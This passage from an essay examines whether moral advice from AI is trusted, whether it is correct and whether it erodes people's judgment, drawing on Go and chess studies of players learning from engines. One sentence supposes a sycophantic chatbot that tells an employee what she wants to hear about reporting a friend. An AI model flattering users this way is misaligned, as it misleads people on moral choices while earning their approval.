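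The belief may not have caused the disagreement, because people may have disliked an answer first and then decided that a machine wrote it. Studies that assign the label at random avoid this problem. In *Me vs. the machine?*, which covered advice in general, people read identical text written by ChatGPT. Those told its true source rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than did those who thought another online worker had written it. This result and the Wharton experiment make a real bias against machine advice likely.

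People may distrust AI moral advice partly because of how they expect machines to reason. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for a better total outcome, and trust it less when it is. But Garcia and colleagues found that their two models were no more utilitarian than the human participants. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted human advisors more but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice.

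### Approval and correctness

High ratings are evidence that AI advice is not obviously foolish or callous. When academics and clergy find a chatbot's answer about as useful as Appiah's, the answer probably contains few mistakes that a careful reader would spot. The ratings also suggest that many people would be willing to use such advice, at least if they did not think much about where it came from.

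For Enoch's argument, though, the employee needs an advisor that is more often right, and approval is a poor measure of that because people tend to approve of advice that fits what they already think. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that participants trusted an AI's moral verdicts more, and were more willing to act on them, when the verdicts matched their prior beliefs. The employee might give an excellent rating to a sycophantic chatbot that assured her that loyal friends keep quiet. The raters in these studies had less at stake, because the dilemmas belonged to strangers, but they also had opinions that could affect their ratings. They never saw what happened to anyone who took the advice.

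According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed. A cultural average may serve the employee well, since most people have sensible views about padded expenses and letting a clerk take the blame. But the same average would mislead her on a question where most people are wrong, and raters who shared the mistake would still give the advice high marks.

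## The view that moral advice from AI weakens the people who take it

Critics worry that people who take moral advice from AI for years may lose the ability to find good answers themselves, even if the advice is right on questions where most people are wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave this worry its best-known form, starting with the case of soldiers.

### From practice to character

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from Aristotle's idea that people acquire virtues by habit. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first with guidance from somebody who is already honest. With practice she comes to see for herself why honesty is good, and she learns whom to tell the truth, when, how and how much. This know-how is a moral skill. It is not yet a virtue, because a person may know how to be honest but do so only when it benefits them. Vallor thinks, however,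 that nobody can have the virtue without the skill.

In 2015 she extended the argument beyond the armed forces, to new media and social robots. She argued that people gain moral skill through repeated practice in making judgments, and that machines that judge for them take away the occasions for that practice. As a result, their moral skill and the character that depends on it would decline or never develop.

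Vallor's main example is automated weapons. Military planners often promise to keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a supervisor can veto the machine's decision to fire. He may have a fraction of a second to do so while watching dozens of drones, which gives him little practice in deciding when force is justified. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that the machines may one day choose better than soldiers do. The supervisor must still recognize a bad choice, and she asks how he could learn to in a profession where people no longer make such choices themselves. She doesn't think ethics textbooks would teach him, and she doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight. *Carebots and Caregivers*, another of her papers, discusses robots that look after old, sick or disabled people and argues that caring for someone has moral value for the carer too. A son whose mother has a robot carer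 may have fewer occasions to learn patience, however well the robot treats her.

Unlike the supervisor, the employee with the expense claims has time to think, and she can argue with the chatbot or close it. An autonomous weapon takes the decision away from the soldier, but a chatbot decides for her only if she lets it, so the third step is less certain here. Landes and colleagues, who apply Vallor's argument to moral advisors, point out that a user who lost access to an advisor that gave no reasons would return to her previous moral state. That would be a failure to improve rather than deskilling, which strictly speaking would leave her worse than she was before she had the advisor.

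### Practical wisdom and a fairer machine

Aristotle called practical wisdom *phronesis*, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, weigh each consideration properly and act accordingly. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI will erode this ability. Yang (2026) explains in *Against Moral Deference* that they set aside the usual complaints about biased algorithms and ask what would be left to worry about if AI decisions became fairer than human ones. Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku later took the question further by imagining an AI with no technical faults.

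One of Eisikovits and Feldman's examples is a telephone appeal for the orphans of police officers. To decide how much to give, a person has to judge whether the appeal is reliable, what else she must pay for this month, how much she has already given away and how this cause compares with others. Someone who makes many such decisions well becomes generous. If an algorithm picked the amount, the orphans might get the right sum, but she would not have practiced generosity. Eisikovits and Feldman think the same of decisions about hiring, lending and punishment. They suspect that people who stop making such judgments at work will also get worse at making them in private life.

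The argument contains two claims that need different support. The first is a prediction that people's judgment will get worse. The second is that using one's judgment is part of living well, so people lose something by handing it over even if the AI never fails and is always available. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes the second claim too. It discusses a joke about schoolboys who spend all day asking the chatbot Claude what to do, which hundreds of people online adopted as an identity. It argues that even perfect results leave people undeveloped if they did none of the work of choosing.

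Eisikovits and Feldman themselves raise the objection that people hurt by human misjudgment, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased manager, have good reason to prefer the fairer machine. Their answer is that people do not value outcomes alone, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth the loss. Enoch's concern for people like the clerk, who suffer from other people's mistakes, still counts against this modest answer.

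### Three losses in the expense case

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three things the employee could lose, although she could lose any one of them without the others.

A person who takes moral advice from AI could lose *ability*. Suppose she always has the chatbot weigh loyalty against fairness, but checks the facts and talks to people herself. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that the first skill she loses will be the narrow one she always delegates. Narrow losses can be harmless, and few people regret being slower at mental arithmetic. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that calculators are a poor comparison, because they are reliable and replace one well-defined skill, while LLMs affect reasoning, writing, judgment and the handling of emotions together,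 and are not reliably correct in any of them. The objection about reliability weakens as models improve, but the objection that LLMs affect many skills at once remains.

She could also lose *responsibility for her choice*, even the first time she uses the chatbot and with her abilities intact. She reports her friend, and when he asks why, she says that the chatbot told her to. She could have worked out her reasons but never did, and she does not think of the decision as hers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully hold a chatbot responsible for its advice, so if she disowns the decision, her friend has no one to argue with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, lists signs that a user is handing over her decisions. One is repeatedly asking "What should I do?" and acting on the answer uncritically. Another is letting the AI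 write personal messages with little input of her own, as the employee would if she pasted the chatbot's message to her friend unchanged.

The third possible loss is *the habit of asking moral questions*, which she relied on when she noticed the dinner receipts, before she opened the chatbot. If the company installed software to flag suspicious claims, she might come to assume that any claim without a flag was fine, and stop noticing problems herself. A questioning advisor would not help, because she would still have to bring it a question. An ordinary test of moral judgment would not detect the change either, because such tests supply the dilemma. But a chatbot could also strengthen the habit. Asking it takes almost no effort and causes no embarrassment, so she may raise doubts that she would otherwise have dropped.

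### Whether institutions are the likelier cause

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that ethical deskilling is a danger but thinks Vallor mistakes its source. Vallor's argument seems to require that soldiers learn military virtue only in war. Hovd tests this on Vallor's own example of such virtue, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American soldiers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism in the American South, and he had been a scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks this upbringing could explain his courage at least as well as his military experience. If military courage is ordinary courage in an unusual setting, soldiers far from the battlefield can still have it. Hovd adds that if only war could teach people to judge war, it would be hard to justify civilian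 control of the army.

Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from a change in what institutions can do. He compares it to basketball, where officials have sometimes changed the rules to weaken a dominant player. The player is as tall and quick as before, but his skills no longer win games. Drones changed the rules for the American military by letting it carry out air strikes with less money, manpower and political risk, and so carry out many more of them. American officials defended the strikes by pointing out that the United States had long targeted enemy leaders from the air. Hovd objects that they ignored scale, and with it the civilians who had to live under armed aircraft day after day. The people in charge may have been as decent as their predecessors, but they lacked the concepts to see that the action had changed.

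Something similar could happen at the employee's company. Suppose new software checks every receipt from the past ten years and finds four thousand small irregularities. Until now, managers have dealt with padded claims through a quiet word. The same managers must now decide whether to discipline a third of the staff. Their skill has not faded through disuse, but they cannot tell from their experience of single cases what would be fair.

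This is a real danger, but it exists alongside the one Vallor describes. She had already accepted that rigid rules and decision templates can deskill soldiers without new machines. Hovd's reply also depends on Thompson having learned courage and decency elsewhere. Automating a weapon does not affect families, churches or scout troops, but people consult chatbots about their friends, marriages and children, and much of Thompson's character formed in those parts of life. The ethicist Charles Ess expects LLMs and similar systems to undermine people's opportunities to acquire virtues as well as to practise them. That concern applies most to the young, who have had less time to develop their character without these systems.

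### Accountability and the easy chair

Yang draws a hopeful conclusion from machines' inability to bear responsibility. He argues that a machine without feelings such as compassion and shame cannot fully grasp why an action matters morally, and that blaming or punishing it does nothing for the victim. People therefore remain accountable for whatever they do on its advice, which gives them a strong reason to examine that advice. He adopts Tsai and Ku's distinction between deferring to an AI and heeding it, where heeding means listening carefully and then deciding for oneself.

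Yang thinks that taking advice from an AI can develop practical wisdom. The advisor can take over routine work. For example, a hospital committee that allocates organs can have an AI compile the medical data and estimate survival, then spend its time on whether length of life matters more than its quality. The advisor can also disagree with its user. If the chatbot recommends going to the manager and the employee thinks this is too harsh, she has to find out which of them is mistaken, and she learns something either way.

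He also argues that people should keep the final decision because errors accumulate. A system that is right 95% of the time at each step will get all five steps of a decision right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and all ten steps of a longer one about 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that none is corrected later. It also applies to people. Someone who is right 90% of the time at each step will get all five right only about 59% of the time. The calculation therefore supports human control only where people make fewer errors than the system or catch the ones it makes.

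Most of Yang's case rests on the claim that accountability makes people think. He considers an objection based on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of a tired man who knows that a walk would refresh him but stays in his chair with a beer and the television. Yang replies that moral decisions have higher stakes than an evening walk. But higher stakes may instead discourage people from thinking. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the advice influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. The paper suggests that people find dilemmas burdensome and will seize on any advice to relieve the burden. If so, accountability could make people more eager for advice by adding to that burden.

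Whether AI advice weakens people's moral judgment probably depends largely on whether anyone will ask for their reasons. An employee who has to explain herself to her friend in person has cause to work out what she thinks. If she can file an anonymous report that the chatbot wrote, she may never need to. Yang describes a condition under which AI advice could train judgment, but he has not shown that ordinary users will meet it.

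He would stop children from relying on AI too much, but he is also relaxed about adults giving up routine moral work, because he trusts them to take it back whenever they feel their skills need sharpening. However, a person whose moral judgment has declined may be the last to notice, because she would need good judgment to do so.

Vallor accepts that machines could also improve moral skill, which she calls upskilling. A military system could inform soldiers about morally important features of the battlefield, or show them how their past decisions compare with norms of honour and restraint, instead of choosing targets. A chatbot that remembered the employee's earlier questions could do the same by pointing out that she had sided with the person she liked better in five disputes out of six, a pattern few friends would track or mention. Vallor would fully automate decisions only where human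 judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate. She does not expect armies to adopt such policies unless their leaders and the systems' designers first agree that moral skill is worth preserving.

### What would count against the argument

Vallor calls deskilling "an empirical question" whose answer depends on how people use a particular technology. Few researchers have tried to answer it for moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative work on moral deskilling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether less practice causes lasting loss of cognitive skills, and for which users and tasks. But the steps of Vallor's argument are specific enough for observations to refute.

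The first step is that moral skill comes from practice. This would be doubtful if people who had made hard moral decisions for decades judged no better than newcomers of similar intelligence and education. The second step is that practice requires real occasions to judge. This would be false if rehearsing invented cases improved people's later conduct as much as making real decisions did, and a chatbot could then supply as much practice as it took away.

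Researchers could test the third step by asking people to keep diaries of the moral questions they face and how they settle them. If chatbot users settled as many for themselves as other people did, chatbots would not be removing occasions to practice moral judgment. The comparison has to allow for what users would have done without a chatbot, since someone who would have done whatever her priest told her loses no practice by asking a chatbot instead.

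The fourth step predicts that regular users will make worse moral judgments on their own than they did before using AI. This prediction would fail if, after years of heavy use, they judged as well without AI as similar people who had never used it. Researchers would have to measure both groups at the start, since people who already find moral decisions difficult may use AI the most. They would also need to test separately whether people notice moral problems, for instance by asking them to add up a pile of expense claims and seeing who mentions the family dinners. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan, argues that the technology is too new and too powerful to wait for a longitudinal study, which leaves shorter experiments as the main source of evidence for now.

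No experiment could refute the claim that exercising judgment is part of a good life. Vallor compares moral skill to craftsmanship, whose disappearance many people would regret even if machines made equally good furniture. Someone who does not share that regret and expects always to have a reliable advisor can accept every finding about lost skill and still prefer the advice.

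## How professional Go changed after AI surpassed human players

AI moral advice is too new for anyone to have followed its users for many years, but archives of the board game Go record how professionals played before and after superhuman AI advice became available. Players study with AI engines between matches but may not use them during a match, as Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The recorded moves therefore show the skill players retained, not help from an engine during play.

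Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but there are far too many possible games for a computer to search, and for years the best programs played only as well as amateurs.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. DeepMind published an article about its method but did not release the program, so players could only study the games it had played. The first public engine stronger than any human was a February 2017 update of a program called Leela. The open-source engine Leela Zero followed on 25 October 2017. Such engines show several good moves for any position, the chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to come next.

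### Better moves after decades without much progress

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the engine KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the human played. The researchers turned the difference into a Decision Quality Index:

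Decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the engine's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

A player's move scores 100 if it matches the engine's. If the engine's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

After allowing for differences between individual players, the researchers found that decision quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years and then climbed after 2016 and 2017. They had expected steady progress over the decades. Their graph shows only the average across all players, so it doesn't show whether the weakest professionals overtook the strongest players of the years before AI. Henrik Karlsson at first wrote that they had in an essay on the study, then added a correction after a reader pointed out the mistake.

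Shin and colleagues also examined whether players had become more inventive. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in the archive. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and later differences score lower. The index tends to fall over time because each game added to the archive makes it harder to be original, but it rose sharply after AI surpassed human players.

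To connect the two results, the researchers estimated how the quality of a move depended on when a professional played it and whether it was the novel move of its game:

Decision quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel) + controls

*After* is 1 for moves made after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones. *Novel* is 1 for the move that left the known paths and 0 for all others. The controls allow for differences between players and between earlier and later moves in a game. Adding up the terms gives four averages, here in percentage points relative to other moves before AI:

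| | Other moves | Novel moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | −0.608 | −0.608 |
| After AI | +0.598 | +0.505 | −0.093 |

Before AI, novel moves (those that departed from known play) were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points worse on average.

In the regression, novelty also accounts for less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. By this definition, each game has one novel move, or about one in every 60 that the researchers studied. The extra 0.515 points on that move raise the average across all moves by less than 0.01 points, out of a total improvement of about 0.6 points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from moves that the study does not count as novel. Leaving old paths early may have helped players find better moves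 later in the game, but the regression does not test this. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether AI made players more inventive and whether this made them play better.

### Whether players only memorized the engine's moves

To test whether professionals had improved simply by memorizing an engine's moves, Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of all moves since 1950, and found a similar rise in the quality of the rest. Karlsson misreads the 40% as the share of the improvement that players could have memorized.

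The researchers then examined positions that players could hardly have prepared for. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every sequence in the archive, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved after AI surpassed human players. So did moves made just after an opponent had strayed from the engine's best line, when a memorized sequence would no longer have helped.

Two further tests checked whether players were copying new moves from AI. The Novelty Index still rose when the researchers counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself, dated as if played just before superhuman AI, so that many moves copied from engines would no longer count as new. This hardly changed the trend.

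These tests make pure memorization unlikely, but each could miss some memorized moves. A player who memorizes the engine's second choice, or the first choice of a different engine, would pass the test that removes KataGo's moves. Even when the whole-board position is new, one corner may be familiar, so a player at move 25 may have memorized a good local move. And 600,000 moves amount to about 10,000 openings, far fewer than professionals could explore at home. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot be the sole explanation, which is a fair reading of their evidence.

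### Who improved, and at which stage of the game

Choi and colleagues studied professional play before and after the first public Go engine appeared in February 2017. They used Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, taking the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before the engine appeared, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's best move would have. Afterward, this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also chose the engine's top move more often. Errors that cut the chance of winning by at least ten points became a third less common, and the worst mistake in a game became about a fifth smaller.

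Players below the median age, about 27, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. The younger group's winning rate against older players also rose, from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% in the next three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger people trust algorithms more and are better at using new technology.

Professionals at every level improved, and the weakest improved slightly more. Move quality rose by up to 49.3% in the bottom groups and up to 44.8% in the top tenth, so the gap between them narrowed.

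The gains were largest in the opening. Younger players improved by 0.203 points more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 points more over the first 180. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) found a similar pattern in 1.3 million moves from matches between South Korean professionals. Each player's first 50 moves improved, but moves 51 to 140 did not.

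Choi and colleagues attribute the larger improvement in openings to uncertainty. With few stones on the board, a game can continue in so many ways that players used to rely on rules of thumb, so an engine's advice is most useful then. A simpler explanation is that openings resemble one another more than middle games do, so what a player learns about an opening at home is more likely to come up in a match. Either way, the improvement faded as games moved away from what players could prepare. If studying with engines had given players a generally better sense of position, they should have played the middle game better too.

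### Seeing what the engine would do next

Professionals could replay AlphaGo's games from 2016, and they discussed them eagerly. Yet Shin, Kim and Kim found that the quality of professionals' moves barely changed until the release of Leela Zero, 19 months after Lee's defeat, and then improved markedly.

Shin, Kim and Kim attribute the delay to what players could see. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so players had to guess the purpose of each one. Leela Zero also showed which other moves it had evaluated, how it scored them, and how it predicted the game would continue. The researchers call this access to the AI's "reasoning processes". The phrase overstates it a little, since the engine never explains in words why a move is good, but players could work out some of the reasons from the sequences of moves it showed.

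Karlsson doubts this explanation. On Go forums, he mostly saw people using engines to find the moves where their chance of winning suddenly dropped, and paying little attention to the reasoning. He suggests that open engines helped by letting players see so many examples of superhuman play that they came to recognize good moves without the old rules of thumb.

A strong amateur who commented on his essay replied that casual players on forums are a poor guide to professionals. When an engine suggests a surprising move, a good player may think the opponent has an obvious reply. She could only wonder why nobody had played that reply in AlphaGo's games, but with Leela Zero she can play it herself, see how the engine punishes it, and find out which stone on the board makes the difference. She can then look for that stone in other games. The commenter added that this works only for players good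 enough to judge the answers they get.

This seems to me a false choice.

The two explanations are compatible, because a player who tries out many replies also sees many examples. Researchers cannot separate their effects using tournament game records. The timing is also not quite settled, since Choi and colleagues found that moves improved soon after the release of Leela in February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero. In both studies, however, the large gains came once players had their own engines to query.

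### Whether the engines caused the improvement

Every professional could use the engines as soon as they appeared, so no study has a clean control group. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also have no records of how much each player used an engine. They instead compare players who probably used engines more with players who probably used them less, such as younger players with older ones. They also compare China and South Korea with Japan, where AlphaGo attracted far less interest and, according to an expert they interviewed, people regard Go as an art form. Move quality rose more in China and South Korea. Older players and Japanese players surely learned from engines too, so these comparisons probably understate the engines' effect.

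Players' move quality did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than a professional. This suggests that a new practice partner was not enough and that players needed an engine better than themselves.

Shin, Kim and Kim came closest to a real comparison group by looking at South Korean players in military service. Men there must serve 18 to 24 months, during which players have little time to study and no powerful computer. Conscripts' moves did not clearly improve after Leela Zero came out, while other players' moves did. But conscripts could enter at most one tournament a month, so they also missed practice against strong opponents and conversation with other professionals. They played so few games that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

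Researchers also scored the moves with the same kind of program that players had trained with, so a player who merely picked up an engine's habits would score better even if those habits didn't help against human opponents. But younger players, whose scores rose most, also began to win more often against older ones, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

Engines very likely caused most of the improvement. Decision quality had barely changed for 66 years, then rose just after the engines arrived. It rose most among the players most likely to use them and in the part of the game that players could best prepare. No one has proposed another cause that fits all of this evidence. The evidence that players improved because they became more inventive is much weaker.

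### Fewer patterns in the corners

Players can improve and still become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied play in the corners of the board, where fighting usually begins. Over centuries, players have worked out standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that leave both sides about equally well placed. The researchers analyzed almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and treated the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern.

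Before 2017, the four most common patterns together made up between 8% and 13% of play. Soon after the first public engine was released, the top four's share reached 37%. The most popular pattern, which had been almost unknown, rose to 18.7% of play.

The researchers also calculated a concentration index, which economists use to tell whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

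Concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. If players used four patterns equally often, each share would be 0.25 and the index would be 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. In professional Go, the index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

A *joseki* is meant to give both players equal chances, and the new patterns came closer to this than the old ones. Players also stopped working out these moves for themselves and spent the time they saved on the later stages of the game, which they could not prepare with an engine.

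The best players converged the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players better understand why an engine's pattern works and how to continue from it. Competition may also play a part, since an inferior pattern is a bigger disadvantage against an opponent who knows how to exploit it. Either way, the convergence was not limited to weak players copying patterns they did not understand.

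This study has no comparison group either. But the share of the leading patterns had been stable for about 15 years, through the spread of online play and the careers of several dominant champions. It then tripled just after the engines came out. A slow change in the game could not easily have caused such a sudden increase.

### A longer view of the opening

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found much less disruption. He studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and looked at the first two moves, one by each player. To measure variety he used Shannon diversity, which gives the number of equally common openings that would be as varied as the real mixture:

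Diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. Ten equally common openings give a diversity of 10. If nearly everyone plays the same opening, diversity is close to 1, no matter how many rare openings the archive contains.

By this measure, variety fell to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when superhuman AI arrived. Beheim also measured how much the mixture of openings changed from one year to the next. This figure jumped in 2018 but has since returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. Openings changed far more in the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan tried ones that earlier generations would have found bizarre.

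Beheim links the long decline in opening variety to how players are organized. Variety was high in the 1970s and early 1980s, when professionals formed many small communities. It fell as travel and then the internet merged them into a few large ones, where a strategy could spread to everyone and displace the alternatives. This is a correlation across a few historical periods in which much else changed, but it fits other research on innovation in groups.

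Human authorities could also make players more alike. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticized an eighth move in one opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win record, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterward.

### How players became more novel and more alike

Shin and colleagues found more novelty after AI, Choi and colleagues found less variety in the corners, and Beheim found only a modest, brief change in openings. All three findings can be right because the studies measured different things.

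Suppose two professionals meet in 2018. Each begins by placing a stone in an empty corner, on a point that players have favored for decades. Beheim would see nothing unusual in these two moves. The players then fight in one of the corners and follow a pattern that was rare before 2017 but that many of their colleagues now use, so concentration rises. Together with the stones elsewhere on the board, the pattern forms a combination that no earlier game in the archive contains. This happens at move 8 instead of move 12, so the Novelty Index rises as well.

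The Novelty Index compares each game with past games, while the concentration index compares games from the same year with one another. When many players adopt the same new habits at once, their games differ from past games but become more like each other. Players can still combine a common corner pattern with other moves in new ways, so a few patterns can produce many different games.

The first two moves changed little, partly because engines played them too. Later engines such as AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against themselves, yet still arrived at the main families of openings that people had developed over centuries. Their play differed from human tradition more often in the corners.

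Choi and colleagues' result is the most important of the three for the question of homogenization. In the part of the game they studied, engines gave clear advice that differed from custom, and professionals largely adopted it. But Beheim's result is a reason not to blame AI for all uniformity. Openings were less varied in 2020 than in 1980, but variety had reached its lowest point before engines arrived, so comparing only those two years could wrongly suggest that engines caused the decline.

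### What leading players say in 2026

Ten years after AlphaGo's victory, professionals disagree about how engines have changed their game. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that competing professionally without AI is now essentially impossible, and that players train to reproduce its moves as closely as they can, even when they do not understand them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, makes the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time. Most of his moves therefore still differ from the engine's first choice.

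Lee, who retired three years after his defeat, regrets the change. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted on a computer chess forum by towforce, 2026). He accepts that players have become stronger. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he compared the difference in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth.

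In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo. Many professionals had practised against engines, but Lantz's *go lives* describes those games as casual and this match as the first serious one of its kind. Shin lost the first game and won the other two (Kwon 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). His victories do not mean that humans have caught up, because he won the second game with a two-stone handicap, a large head start at this level (Cheon 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*).

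In his account of the match, reported by the website Live in the Future, he said that copying AI moves had drawn him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he had learned to build up the board in his own style instead. An engine's move may be the best one only for a player who can handle the complications that follow. One player's explanation of three games is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view of the commenter on Karlsson's essay, who thought that players need enough skill to use an engine's answers.

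Engines have also changed how players discuss their games. Professionals used to replay games together and argue about which moves had been mistakes. In a 2021 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo said that such discussions had become almost meaningless because an engine shows exactly how much each move hurts a player's position. He also said that engines had given him limitless help in developing his skill. A contributor to *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks that engines are poor partners for reviewing a game because they are so strong, and that players have lost a valuable part of their culture by turning to them. Players who once had to defend a move to a colleague can now look up its score. Their moves may be better as a result, but they get less practice in giving reasons, which an index of move quality would not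 measure.

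## How chess players learn from engines

Chess offers better comparison groups than Go for studying how people learn from engines. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but hardly reached the Soviet Union before 1989. More recently, researchers randomly assigned some club players to get more help from an engine than others.

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when she loses. A novice has a rating of about 800 and the world champion one of nearly 2,900. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) puts the engine Stockfish, which anyone can use for free on the website Lichess, at 3,641. The gap between two ratings predicts the result:

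Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two equal players can each expect to score 0.5, while a player with a 100-point lead can expect to score 0.64.

### Practice against the first chess computers

Players used the first chess computers as practice opponents, though early models played like amateurs at best. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that these computers still helped players improve by standing in for human training partners, who were often scarce. The study covers about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union, and more than 500,000 games played between 1970 and 2000.

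Before 1977, the ratings of Western and Soviet players followed the same trend. Western players then pulled ahead, and their advantage faded after 1989, when Soviet players could also buy chess computers. Access to the computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. This lifts the player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.516.

The gain is small, but regular practice could probably produce a larger one. Gaessler and Piezunka knew which region players lived in, but not whether they owned a chess computer. A 1987 market survey suggested that only about one in six West German chess players did. Strong players also had little to learn from a weak machine, and most of the improvement came from players weaker than the best model on sale that year. Players in countries with few chess events gained more, as one would expect if the machines replaced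 human partners.

Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence that the machines caused the improvement. Early chess computers always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so their owners usually took White. If practice with the machines caused the improvement, players should have improved more as White than as Black. The researchers used Stockfish to measure average centipawn loss, which is how much worse a player's moves are than the best available ones, in hundredths of a pawn. It fell by 0.71 in games as White and by 0.38 as Black. Only the drop as White was statistically significant, and the difference between the two drops was not. The timing is stronger evidence, because the Western advantage appeared when the machines did and faded once both regions had them.

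### Human mistakes that machines do not make

Chess computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who train against them see fewer of the sudden blunders that human opponents make, and may get less practice at punishing them. Gaessler and Piezunka tested this in about 93,000 games between players from the two regions. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the largest tenth.

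When an opponent blundered, the chance of winning rose by 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers, but by only 30 points for players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that machines are imperfect substitutes for human partners and suggest that a training program should occasionally blunder as a person would.

The players with access were still more likely to win, by almost 8 percentage points in games without a blunder and about 5 in games with one. Part of the difference between those figures may also be because a better player would have won some of the games with a blunder anyway. Practice against machines seems to have left a small gap in what people learned, but it did not make them worse at beating other people.

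### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Engines later became far stronger than any human. They could show players the best move in a position, but not the general idea behind it, which players could have used in other positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

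AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers before it suggests a move. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. For a familiar concept such as control of space, they could find the weights from positions that people had already labelled. For an unknown concept they had no labels, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. They picked positions in which two versions of the program, one rated 75 Elo points above the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences that it considered and rejected. They then looked for the smallest weights that gave the chosen sequence at least as high a score at every step:

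Minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

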